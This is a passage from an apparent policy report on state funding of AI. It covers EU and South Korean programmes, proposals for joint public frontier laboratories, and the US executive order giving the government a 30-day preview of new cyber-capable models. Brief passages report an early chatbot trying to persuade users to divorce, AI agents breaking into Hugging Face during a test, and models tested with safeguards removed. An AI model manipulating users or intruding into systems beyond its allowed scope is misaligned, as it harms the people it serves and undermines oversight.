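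### The planned Sovereign Tech Equity Fund

The Commission also wants to buy shares through its Sovereign Tech Equity Fund, which it was still setting up in early December 2026. The fund could invest in companies and projects in AI, semiconductors or space connectivity, according to Hürriyet Daily News, so AI developers might get only part of the money.

The fund is planned at €50 billion, but reaching that depends on private investors, whom the Commission cannot order to take part. Gupta (2026) argues in *Why the EU's €50bn bet on AI and quantum* that the EU tends to meet its targets when it buys something itself or guarantees a market, and to miss them when it relies on private money. By that standard, the public orders for gigafactory computing are more likely to be delivered than the fund. Warso and Keseru would probably advise against counting either headline figure as money spent.

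The fund's shares would not bring earlier access to models. They might help keep a company in Europe if the fund bought enough votes to block a sale or negotiated a veto like the one the White House holds over US Steel. Investors might then offer less for the remaining shares, because the highest bidder would often be from outside Europe.

### South Korea's contest

South Korea's government asked its companies to compete directly with the leading foreign models. In August 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT chose five teams out of 15 applicants to build foundation models, large general-purpose models that others can adapt. The teams were led by these organisations:

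- LG AI Research, part of the electronics group LG
- SK Telecom, a telephone company
- Naver Cloud, part of the country's largest internet company
- NC AI, part of the games company NCSoft
- Upstage, a start-up

The ministry's target was a model that performed at least 95 per cent as well as the world's leading models. It planned to test the teams about every six months and narrow them to two by 2027.

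The South Korean government pledged about 530 billion won (roughly $390 million) in total, mostly as computing time, data and help with recruiting researchers. It rented chips from two of the teams, SK Telecom and Naver, which used their own chips for their own models. The other three teams started with about 500 chips each and could expect more if they stayed in the contest. Over a year, 500 chips provide 4.4 million chip-hours, less than a twentieth of EFAI's allowance. The companies also spent their own money, so public funding covers only part of the models' cost.

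In January 2026 the ministry removed two teams instead of the one it had planned. It removed NC AI because of its scores. Naver Cloud had scored well enough to continue, but the ministry decided that its model was not independent enough. The ministry wanted teams to train their own weights from scratch. Naver's model used an encoder, which turns pictures into numbers that the rest of the model can process, with weights from Qwen, a family of models made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

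The decision hurt the ministry as well as Naver, because the ministry's programme lost one of the country's most experienced developers over a single component. But a government that is paying for a domestic source of models has a reason to insist that its own companies know how to train every part, even though companies all over the world build on Qwen and doing so saves money. In February the ministry added another start-up, Motif Technologies, which brought the number of teams back to four.

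All five initial teams published the weights of their first-round models. Anyone could download them, though the licences differed, and the South Korean government did not need exclusive rights to use them. Publication also made it easier to check whether the models were original. When the head of another Korean AI company suggested that Upstage had copied parts of its model from China's Z.ai, Upstage showed its training records at a public meeting, and the accuser later apologised.

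How close the contest came to its 95 per cent target depends on which foreign models are used for comparison. LG, whose K-EXAONE model came first in January, reported that the model averaged 72 points on 13 tests, or 104 per cent of the 69 points averaged by a version of Qwen3 released in 2025. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave K-EXAONE 32 points on its own index, seventh among models with open weights. The best closed models scored about 50, so K-EXAONE reached less than two-thirds of their score. Index points are not proportional to ability, but LG was clearly closer to the leading open models than to the strongest commercial ones. American developers released several more capable models later in 2026.

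### Are the sums too small?

If reaching the frontier depends on money, these programmes have little chance. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent about $108 million a day on computing and infrastructure. The budget for SPRIND's entire contest would have covered little more than one day of that spending, and EFAI's private pledges, which cover five years, about eight days. CFG, which supported a European laboratory, cited an Epoch AI estimate that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets would be able to train frontier models. In November 2026 a group of scientists and business leaders appealed to the EU to invest more, according to Interia Biznes' *Liderzy nauki, biznesu i technologii biją na alarm ws. AI*.

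SPRIND agrees that Europe cannot win by building the same models more cheaply. Jano Costard, its head of challenges, said that a laboratory that copied what the leaders did five years ago would end up "five years behind". The contest therefore excludes copies of existing models, small gains in efficiency and plans that rely mainly on more computing power. Each team had to propose at least a tenfold improvement in an important measure, such as the amount of data or energy a model needs. One team is training a model on the weights of other neural networks instead of on text or images.

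A method that cut training costs tenfold would let a small laboratory spend €100 million on a model that would cost others €1 billion. But a leading developer that learned the same method could spend €1 billion and get what would previously have cost €10 billion. The small laboratory would keep its advantage only while the method stayed secret or its rivals were slow to adopt it.

The European programmes differ on secrecy. SPRIND expects its teams to discover "technical secrets" and build companies around them, which gives them some protection from larger rivals. OpenAI and Google could use EFAI's open research as well as European start-ups could, and they could test a new method at full scale sooner than the start-ups could. Open publication would still benefit European researchers and users, but it is not a good way for a small laboratory to overtake a large one.

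A method that beats existing ones in experiments on a few hundred chips may lose its advantage on 100,000. SPRIND tries to address this by asking final-stage teams for clear scaling laws, which predict how a model will improve with more computing or data. Investors could then judge whether a model costing €1 billion was likely to work before paying for it.

Private investors have already backed some new European laboratories on a much larger scale. AMI Labs in Paris raised over $1 billion in its first funding round, Ineffable Intelligence in London raised $1.1 billion and Recursive Superintelligence, also in London, raised $650 million. These investments make SPRIND's target of €1 billion for each winner more plausible, but raise the question of why the teams in its contest need public money. Otterbach answers that three companies are too few and that Europe needs thirty. According to The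 Next Web, the contest is for researchers who have a promising idea but lack the computing, legal help and business experience to turn it into a laboratory. Famous founders can more easily go straight to investors.

### The case for independence

A government may want a domestic model even if it never catches up with the leading ones. *European Public AI* (Tarkowski and Sieker, 2026) describes an industry in which a few companies outside Europe control everything from computing and data to finished applications. Those companies could raise their prices or stop serving a country, and their own governments could force them to do either. When the eight-company initiative was announced in Paris, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year. She wanted Europe to invest where its dependence was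 most dangerous.

How useful a weaker model is depends on the work. A tax office that sorts letters or a court that translates documents could probably manage with a model that is a year behind, particularly if it can run the model on its own machines. But an agency that defends computer networks would have a serious gap in its defences if it relied on an older domestic model without access to the most capable frontier models, because attackers using a stronger model may find flaws that the domestic one misses.

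Importing chips also limits a country's independence. South Korea's teams trained their models on chips from Nvidia, an American company. The South Korean government can keep using the published models even if relations with Washington worsen, but the country's companies would struggle to train much larger ones without new chips.

Domestic models can still improve a government's bargaining position when it buys foreign ones. A ministry that can do most of its work with a Korean or European model can refuse a foreign contract that is expensive or has unacceptable conditions. It then has to accept a foreign developer's terms only for tasks that need the strongest model, and the government can spend the savings on better access for those tasks.

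## Proposals for a state-backed frontier project

Several groups of researchers have designed public AI projects much larger than those in Europe and South Korea, but none has been built. The table compares four designs, one of which combines two similar proposals for middle-sized countries.

| Design | Who pays, and how much | Who holds the weights | Who uses the model first | When companies may sell it |
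|---|---|---|---|---|
| US partnership for defence | Governments through contracts, alongside private investors; no total given | Not settled; probably the companies | Not settled | Not settled; companies stay in business |
| US-led allied partnership | The United States, its allies and companies; possibly hundreds of billions of dollars | The partnership, and perhaps licensed organisations in member countries | The US government, then allies | Once the partnership licenses them |
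| Partnership of middle-sized countries | Members, in money, chips, data or staff; about $6.6 billion for one leading training run in 2028 | The founders decide, or each country holds its own version | Members' governments and companies | Under licence, or through national AI companies |
| "CERN for AI" | The EU, member countries and companies; €30 billion to €35 billion over three years | Everyone, licensed companies or only the institute, depending on the danger | Everyone for safe models; full members for sensitive ones | At once for open models; under licence for riskier ones |

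### A US partnership for defence

In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, a 2024 paper from the Hoover Institution at Stanford University, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues propose that the United States and its allies find out what hostile states and criminals could do with the most advanced AI, and prepare defences. Private companies would do most of the work because governments lack the staff and computers. Some of it would be dangerous. Governments and companies might train models specifically to do harm, much as vaccine researchers work with deadly viruses.

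Under the proposal, the government would pay the companies directly through contracts. These would preferably be long, because a company needs more assurance than Congress's annual budgets provide before it builds an expensive data centre.

The "indirect" money comes from private investors, and government revenue probably could not replace it. The government therefore has an interest in keeping the companies profitable enough to attract investment. It could help them without paying them, for example by speeding up data centre permits or setting safety standards that give companies some protection from lawsuits. If it also provided capital, it would gain more say in how they handle risks.

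In return, the companies would accept duties to the public. Zelikow and colleagues compare the companies with railways, which American law treated as "common carriers" with obligations to their customers. Governments might require an AI developer to serve certain companies and countries, or to refuse others. They might also limit mergers, to stop a developer using public support to gain an unfair advantage. If a developer received scarce chips for defence work, for instance, the contract could bar it from using them for its commercial products.

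The paper doesn't say who would hold the weights or how long the government might use a model before other customers. It does identify a legal route to exclusive use, the Defense Production Act, which it interprets as allowing the government to make "even exclusive claims" on the energy, chips and software products it needs for defence. Such claims would go further than the priority orders for vaccine equipment, which did not forbid sales to others.

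### A US-led allied partnership

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a joint project to train the largest models. Its members would be the United States, allies such as the United Kingdom, Japan and the Netherlands, and leading AI and chip companies. Belfield expected one training run to cost $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade, and the computers to cost about ten times as much. Few companies could risk that much money alone, so governments, companies and investors would share the cost.

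The proposed AI partnership is modelled on the F-35 programme, in which the United States developed a fighter aircraft with several allies. Partner countries fell into three tiers, which reflected how much they paid, what technology they received, which contracts their companies could bid for and when they got the aircraft. In the AI partnership, the US government would likewise have first access and the final say. Allies would negotiate their terms before joining, and could complain or leave afterwards.

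The data centres would be in the United States, and American security agencies would protect them. After training a model, the partnership could keep the weights and let users in member countries use the model online, or it could send the weights to licensed companies and public agencies, which would adapt the model and sell access in their own countries. Inspectors would check that licence holders did not copy the weights or give the model dangerous abilities. Belfield compares this with shipping nuclear fuel to power stations under international inspection.

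The partnership would not ban private training runs. It would draw the largest ones in by controlling the supply of chips, in these steps:

1. Developers have already ordered the current generation of chips, so the partnership signs an advance purchase for the next one.
2. It uses those chips to train a pilot model, with thorough safety tests and strict security.
3. If the pilot succeeds, members pay for another generation of chips and a larger model.
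4. Chip makers then sell each new generation to the partnership first, and later perhaps only to the partnership, for a set period.
5. When the partnership moves on to newer chips, it sells or transfers the old ones to licensed organisations.

Suppose a new chip does 2.5 times as much work as the previous one, and the partnership buys the first million. A private developer would need 2.5 million older chips, plus the buildings and electricity for them, to match the partnership's training run in the same time. Joining the partnership would probably be cheaper. A developer that stayed outside could still train smaller models or adapt the partnership's.

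This plan assumes that developers need the newest chips to stay at the frontier, and Belfield accepts that the plan would be much less attractive if better methods reduced that need. Governments would also have to override existing computing contracts, buy them out or wait for them to end, and Anthropic alone has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing. Because Google designs some of its own AI chips, the rules would have to cover chip factories as well as companies that sell chips. If the partnership did buy every new chip, a frontier developer might see little difference from a ban.

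### Middle-sized countries working together

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, November 2025) argues for a partnership without the United States or China. It says that countries such as Canada, France and South Korea cannot reach the frontier separately, but might do so together. The United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent. Of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning, 87 came from or worked in a country other than the United States or China.

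The authors estimate the cost of a leading training run by starting at $480 million in 2025 and multiplying by 2.4 each year:

cost in 2028 = $480 million × 2.4³ ≈ $6.6 billion

The computers for a leading project would cost about $20.6 billion by then. Members would also have to pay for staff and smaller experiments. If final runs took up the same share of research computing as at the three developers Denain and Wu studied, a project with a $6.6 billion final run would need about $29 billion to $66 billion of research computing in total. Under the proposal, the project would try to spend less by choosing promising methods that need less computing, as the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral have done.

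Members could contribute money, computing time, data or researchers. One option is to give each country access in proportion to its contribution. If one country paid €4 billion and another provided computing time worth €1 billion, the first could use four times as much of the model's capacity as the second when chips were scarce. Another option is to give all members the same licence and let each pay for the computing it uses. Smaller countries would probably prefer this, but larger ones would have less reason to contribute more.

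The founders would decide whether to license the weights, run the model centrally, publish it or combine these approaches. Abecassis and colleagues assume licensing for the purposes of their paper. They want members' companies to have guaranteed, cheap access so these companies can build products without depending on a foreign supplier.

*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more commercial project. Airbus began when European governments combined their struggling aircraft industries to compete with American manufacturers. France took on final assembly, Germany the fuselage, the United Kingdom the wings and Spain the tail. The governments also promised to buy aircraft, which helped Airbus survive until it could sell them widely.

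A joint "Public AI Company" would do the pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. It would also share computing and sell through a single online service. In each country, a national company or laboratory would adapt the model to local languages and run it in local data centres. Tan and colleagues compare these national organisations with national airlines, which own and operate aircraft that Airbus built. For example, a Japanese company could sell its own version while a Spanish one served the Spanish government. Neither would have to wait for permission from the US government, although both would probably still need American chips.

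Governments could support the project through advance purchases, shares or access to public data and computing. One proposal would start with ten people from two laboratories, who would work for three months with existing open models and about 100,000 GPU-hours, worth roughly $150,000. This pilot could show whether the laboratories can cooperate and whether anyone wants the product. It would provide little evidence of whether they could train a frontier model, for which the proposal mentions a price of $2 billion.

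Finding users may be just as hard. According to Tan and colleagues, ChatGPT had nearly 80 per cent of the world market for consumer chatbots in July 2025, while Mistral's chatbot had less than 4 per cent even in France. Public services could use the joint model from the start, but people and companies would still compare it with ChatGPT.

### CERN for AI

CERN is the European physics laboratory near Geneva, where many countries share particle accelerators that none of them could easily afford alone. The think tank CFG has published two papers on a similar institute for AI. Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, in *CERN for AI*, put its cost at €30 billion to €35 billion over three years. Their detailed estimate adds up to €31.5 billion:

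| Item | Cost over three years |
|---|---|
| 200,000 Nvidia "superchips", each containing two AI chips | €13 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and other physical equipment | €6.5 billion |
| Connections between the chips | €5 billion |
| Staff | €4.5 billion |
| Energy | €1.5 billion |
| Other operating costs | €1 billion |

The institute would have 400,000 AI chips, about 35 times EFAI's allowance. Even so, at its rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would spend about as much on computing and infrastructure in one year as the institute's entire three-year budget. The staff budget also looks low, allowing €500,000 a year for each of 3,000 people, well below what Anthropic pays on average.

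The EU, member governments and private partners would provide most of the money at the start. Juijn and colleagues also suggest that EU countries could borrow jointly, as they did during the Covid-19 pandemic. Later, companies could fund particular research programmes in return for some rights to the results, and the institute could rent out spare chips.

The second CFG paper, by Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025), in *Building CERN for AI*, sets out how the institute would distribute its models. The rules would change as the models became more dangerous:

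- The institute would publish the weights of models that it judged safe enough, so anyone could use them and companies could build products straight away.
- If publication was too risky, it would license the weights to approved companies in exchange for funding. These companies could adapt the model and sell access to it.
- If a model raised extreme security concerns, the institute would keep the weights and run the model itself. Customers could pay to use it, and the income might exceed what the institute needed for research.

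Companies would therefore have the least control over the most dangerous models, which might also be the most valuable. A board of member governments would have to approve each significant decision about distribution. Each country's voting power could depend partly on how much it had invested.

Full members would include EU countries and close partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. They would pay more than partial members, and only they would have access to the models with the highest security. Partial members could use less sensitive research and models that the institute ran online.

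Security would also have two tiers, based on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. Open research would need only level 1 or 2, enough to stop amateurs and most opportunistic attackers. Sensitive models would need level 3 or 4. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and level 4 should stop most ordinary operations by the best-equipped states. Neither level would reliably stop an operation that such a state made a top priority. Juijn and colleagues accept that the institute might have to move to level 5 as its models became more valuable.

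### The case for members using a model first

The best argument for early government use is that defenders need time. A model that can find flaws in software can help people repair that software or attack it. If a government has the model first, it can look for flaws in hospitals' and power companies' systems before criminals can use the same model. It can also test what a hostile state might do with the model and prepare countermeasures, which is what Zelikow and colleagues want their partnership to do.

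The same authors oppose publishing the weights of frontier models without independent tests. Publication is irreversible, and it would let users remove the safeguards or train the model on virology papers to make it more helpful to someone building a biological weapon. Later improvements can also make a model more capable than it was when first tested. The authors therefore want evaluators to remove the safeguards and retrain the model themselves before anyone publishes the weights.

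Taxpayers may also want something in return for their money. Suppose ten countries pay €1 billion each for a model and publish its weights. An eleventh country gets them for nothing, so each of the ten might have preferred to let the others pay. Countries have a better reason to join if only members can use the model, or if outsiders have to pay for it. Licence fees could also fund the next model, and early access could give members' companies an advantage over foreign competitors.

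Members could get the model first and at a low price while the partnership sold it to everyone else, so this does not require exclusive use. Selling it widely would also bring in more money than keeping it to members. Only the security argument justifies shutting other users out, and it applies only to models that could do serious harm.

### The case for open release

The opposite principle, "public money, public AI", is that people who have paid for a model through their taxes should be able to use it without paying again. Tan and colleagues give an economic reason for public investment that also supports wide access. One person's use of a model's weights does not prevent anyone else from using them, and new products built on the model can benefit people who never use it directly. Private companies therefore invest less in such models, and restrict them more, than would be best for society.

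In the example of ten countries, giving an eleventh country a copy would leave the others no worse off, provided that it uses its own chips. If it were excluded, whatever its companies and universities could have done with the model would be lost. Published weights also let independent researchers check the model for faults, and no government or company can take the model away from a hospital that has already downloaded it.

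Open release doesn't benefit everyone equally, however. Tan and colleagues point out that using an open model still requires expensive computing and engineering, so the largest cloud companies may profit most. A start-up with 100 chips could download the same weights as Google but could not serve nearly as many customers. Governments could reduce this difference by running the model on public computers, as the proposed national AI companies would.

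The choice between open release and restricted access depends on whether countries would pay for the model without special access and how much harm people could do with it. France helped pay for BLOOM, which anyone could download, but a government might hesitate to pay a share of €30 billion on the same terms. A model that translates Latvian well is a much better candidate for publication than one that can break into computer networks. Under CFG's rules, the institute would release safe models openly and restrict dangerous ones, though it would probably lose licence income from the models it gave away.

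Members could also use a model for six months and then publish it. This would give their companies an early advantage and their security agencies time to repair software. But a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would probably still be dangerous after six months.

### Concentrated power and racing

A government that controls the strongest AI might use it to watch or manipulate its own citizens. The allied partnership could increase this danger by reducing the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to one. Belfield replies that a few large companies already control the technology and do not answer to voters. Under the partnership, several democratic governments and companies would know what the project was doing, and Congress and the courts could investigate it.

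That reply is weaker than it appears, because the US government would still make the final decisions. An ally that disagreed could leave, but it would probably lose access to the models. The threat to leave would carry more weight if the ally supplied something the others needed. The Netherlands, for example, has ASML, which makes essential machines for chip factories. CFG's institute would protect smaller members better if major decisions required a majority too large for any single country to reach alone.

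Open release spreads power more widely, but also spreads dangerous abilities. Licensing the model to many organisations would be a compromise because no single government would control all its uses, although each licence would add another place where someone could steal the weights.

Other countries might respond to a large Western project by speeding up their own and taking less care over safety. They might even threaten to attack it. Belfield thinks an allied project would cause less alarm than a purely American one, since so many partners would find it hard to keep plans for a surprise attack secret. Its members could also show rivals edited versions of their safety assessments. If the partnership had a large lead, it could spend more time on tests.

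China would have reason to doubt this reassurance. The partnership would extend the export controls that already keep the best chips from Chinese companies, and its members would still have the strongest models. Belfield accepts that rivals could feel threatened. The Hoover proposal might cause less alarm because it leaves open whether governments should pay for work towards artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at nearly all mental work). But its defensive research would need some of the world's most advanced models, and a rival could easily mistake a model trained to simulate attacks for a weapon.

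Stopping public projects would not end the AI race. Juijn and colleagues argue that companies already release products too early, citing an early Microsoft chatbot that tried to persuade users to divorce. A public laboratory with secure funding would face less pressure to sell something quickly, though ministers might press it to produce a success before an election.

### Bureaucracy and falling behind

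Public projects can be slow and expensive. The F-35 programme, Belfield's model for the allied partnership, is notorious for delays and cost overruns. Governments may also choose partners for political reasons. Tan and colleagues give the examples of Northvolt, a European battery maker that went bankrupt, and Gaia-X, a European cloud computing project troubled by disputes among its members.

Their remedy is to start with a few laboratories, avoid permanent national quotas and close the company if it misses clear targets. CFG would let governments set the institute's strategy but keep them out of daily decisions. The institute would also need freedom to pay high salaries. These rules would help, but the parliaments funding the institute would want to know how it spent the money, and a country paying several billion euros would probably ask for a data centre or jobs.

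Strict security would slow the work further. Belfield describes government facilities where staff work in windowless rooms, leave their phones outside and need permission to attend foreign conferences. Researchers with offers from private companies might not accept these conditions. Yet a project with weaker security might lose its weights to a foreign intelligence service, and its members would then have paid for a model that their rivals could also use.

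A slow project could also fall behind commercial developers. Early access to its model would then be worth very little, and members would do better to buy a stronger one than to wait. Abecassis and colleagues reply, like supporters of Europe's existing programmes, that a foreign supplier could cut the buyer off. Open models reduce this risk, and when Abecassis and colleagues wrote, they were only about three months behind the best closed models in some abilities. But that gap could grow if governments stop companies from publishing more dangerous models, as they might.

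The authors also argue that a partnership would be worthwhile even if it never produced a frontier model. It would train researchers, improve public services and strengthen its members' position in negotiations. These are good reasons for some public investment, but they do not by themselves justify tens of billions of euros, because a smaller project could provide many of the same benefits.

Juijn and colleagues expect that if CERN for AI failed to produce competitive models, it would recover much of its infrastructure investment by renting its chips to companies and universities. It would have to do so quickly, because Petropoulos and colleagues put the average life of AI chips at four years. If the institute found after three years that its research had failed, the chips from its first year would have only about a year left.

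## The US government's 30-day preview of new models

The US government can test many frontier models before their release, although it did not pay for their development. It first obtained this access in 2024 through agreements with two developers. In June 2026 President Trump asked developers to give the government their most capable models for cyber attack and defence up to 30 days before any other outside organisation. During that time, agencies may also be able to use a model for other work, such as searching government networks for security flaws, but only on terms they agree with the developer.

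### The testing agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic made the first agreements in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The two companies promised the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) access to their major new models before and after public release. NIST's testing unit, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

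Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. Testers can then measure whether a model that would normally refuse to write a program for breaking into a network is able to write one. This matters because users sometimes find ways around safeguards. CAISI may therefore see a more capable version than any paying customer does, but only to evaluate it. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

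This access costs the government very little. CAISI's budget is $15 million. Anthropic spent more than that on computing and infrastructure every three and a half hours in the third quarter of 2026. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo from the think tank Third Way, argues that CAISI cannot test models systematically on this budget and needs at least $100 million a year.

The public has also lost access to some of the results. In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

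### How the executive order works

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. An earlier draft had given the government 90 days with each model. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) called the cut to 30 days a minor win for the technology industry. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave several departments until 1 August to set up this process:

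1. Agencies develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold. A model above it is a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on is covered.
3. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and others.
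4. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before the date on which it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, and the partners get the model early.

Only cyber capabilities count towards the threshold, so the order would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

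The order's wording leaves some doubt about who sets the threshold. It first gives that task to the Treasury, the Pentagon (acting through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through CISA). Its next sentence gives "such a determination" to the NSA director, which could mean the threshold, the decision on each model, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both.

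### When the 30 days begin

The order counts the 30 days back from the planned release to trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. For example, if a developer plans to give a covered model to its partners on 1 March 2027 and to everyone else on 29 March, the government could have it from 30 January, which is 30 days before any other outside organisation and 58 days before the public. The order limits only the government's head start over the partners, so the partners' head start over the public could last a week or a year.

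Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer five. Whether the preview delays a launch depends on which version the developer shares. If its own staff are still testing the model, the government can work alongside them, and the launch date may not change. But in August officials encouraged companies to share versions as close as possible to public release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A developer that finished its model and then waited for the government would lose up to a month of sales.

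The phrase "other trusted partners" implies that the government is itself a trusted partner, and the first to get access. The order does not define the term, but it says early access should strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, so power companies, banks and hospitals are obvious candidates.

### What "voluntary" means

Section 3(c) rules out using that section to create a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing AI models. A developer can decline to take part, and the order sets no penalty for declining. A developer that takes part gets no new legal rights, so it could not use the order to sue if an agency returned its results late.

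The president probably could not have made the process compulsory by order alone. The legal website Just Security noted that the order invokes no statute, and predicted that courts would quickly block a permit system without one. A month before the signing, Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, considered which existing laws might authorize a compulsory process and thought the Defense Production Act an unlikely basis. The act's power to gather information about industry is meant to find weak points in supply chains, and using it to make a company hand over an unreleased model would stretch that power a long way.

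But the government can pressure developers in other ways. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Although the order itself contains no threats, a developer planning a launch now has to consider what might happen if it refuses a request. The law firm Ropes & Gray had already warned in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the voluntary steps could become expectations.

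### Testing or use?

The order makes the government's access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and use. It leaves the details to a separate framework, which the White House has not published. The central question is whether agencies may use a model in their work or only test it, and the answer can only be inferred from the order's wording.

Some of the order's provisions suggest that the government's access is for more than testing. The NSA director decides whether a model is covered before the 30 days of access begin, so agencies that only wanted to measure its cyber capabilities would already have done much of that measurement. Trusted partners get the model to protect their systems, and the order treats the government as one of them. Section 2 also directs CISA to help agencies, states and local utilities obtain covered frontier models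 as defensive tools "where appropriate", though it does not mention models awaiting release. The commentator binarybreakaway (2026) concluded in *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* that the government would use the models to scan federal systems and critical infrastructure for weaknesses.

Other evidence suggests a narrower purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the 30 days as time to examine a model and test what it could do in attack and defence. A separate presidential memorandum of 5 June, known as NSPM-11, covers everyday use. It directs national security agencies to adopt the most advanced models quickly from several suppliers, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Agencies would normally acquire these models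 through purchase contracts.

The order is best read as allowing the government to use a model operationally if the developer agrees, but not entitling it to do so. If a developer agreed that CISA could scan hospital software with a new model, the government would have exclusive use of the model for that purpose for up to 30 days. If the developer allowed only tests, the government would have only evaluation access. In either case, an agency would need the developer's agreement to use the model for its ordinary work, and a contract to keep using it after the preview ended. The mapping agency that bought the Ikonos pictures in 2001 had a much stronger right, but it paid about $2 million a month.

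Cost could also limit use, because the order does not provide for the expense of running a model. Suppose searching one large program for flaws takes 100 million tokens of output. At $50 per million tokens, the price of Anthropic's Fable 5.1, that would cost $5,000. Searching 10,000 such programs would cost $50 million, more than three times CAISI's budget, unless the developer gave a discount or covered the cost.

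### The unpublished framework

A White House official told Semafor that the administration had finished the framework on schedule by 1 August (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). Companies had sent back changes to a draft. When the White House presented the final version to them a few days later, it did not let them scan or photograph it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it. Most of what they do know comes from unnamed people who spoke to Axios.

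| | Executive order | Framework, as Axios reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold of cyber capability | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks |
| Models with open weights | No exemption | Excluded |
| Who reviews a model | The NSA director decides whether it is covered | Officials from several offices take part |
| Security during the preview | "Appropriate" requirements | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |
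| Trusted partners | The developer and the government choose them | Unclear, including whether foreign governments can qualify |

The security rules would suit laboratory testing better than use by staff across the government, which is another reason to doubt that agencies have much freedom to use the models.

The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risks". One source told Axios that the government was in effect telling companies they would know a new frontier model when they were making one. That may work for OpenAI or Anthropic, whose staff talk to officials regularly, but it is much less helpful to a company that has never talked to them.

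The preview excludes open models. If a developer published the weights of a model that was very good at hacking, attackers and defenders would get it on the same day. But the strongest open models have so far come out some months after closed ones of similar ability, so a preview of the closed ones can still warn defenders what to expect.

The preview also comes too late to prevent harm from earlier versions of a model, because the government receives the model only for the last 30 days of its development. OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, during a test in July 2026, and other developers have disclosed similar incidents. Axios found that the framework has no process for companies to report such incidents publicly.

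### The White House accord

On 29 September the administration obtained further promises, this time about how companies supervise themselves. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*; Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

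The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published some. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

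None of these dated commitments gives the government a model or lets it delay a model's release. The accord could still make the preview more reliable if companies asked their auditors to check that they released the same version they gave the government. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, is not among the six signatories.

### The case for the preview

Early access to a model, whether state-backed or private, could give defenders time to prepare. Ball and Frazier argued for a preview of private models in May, after Anthropic had withheld Mythos from general release. The UK's AI Security Institute had found that Mythos could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person about 20 hours.

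A large bank may be able to prepare for a model with strong hacking abilities by itself, but a small charity or a county election office often lacks the staff. Ball and Frazier imagined a developer releasing one a few days before the November elections. Even if nobody attacked the voting systems, losing candidates could claim that someone had, and officials would struggle to disprove it. With a few weeks' notice, CISA could warn election offices and, if it judged a serious incident imminent, use an existing emergency fund to pay for help.

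Unlike the order, their proposal called for CAISI to run the tests, using methods it had made public, and allowed two or three weeks, which they thought would be enough. They expected developers to agree, because a company that skipped the tests would be blamed for any attacks that followed and might provoke Congress into passing a stricter law.

How much defenders gain from the preview depends on how quickly flaws are repaired once they are found. An agency might discover a hole in a hospital's software within days, but the supplier then has to write a repair and every hospital has to install it. Thirty days could easily be too short for that. The order also sets up a clearinghouse to check reported flaws and distribute repairs, which may help a rural hospital more than access to the model itself. The preview also creates a risk, because government systems holding sensitive details about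 new models would attract attackers, as the Congressional Research Service warned.

### Criticisms and possible repairs

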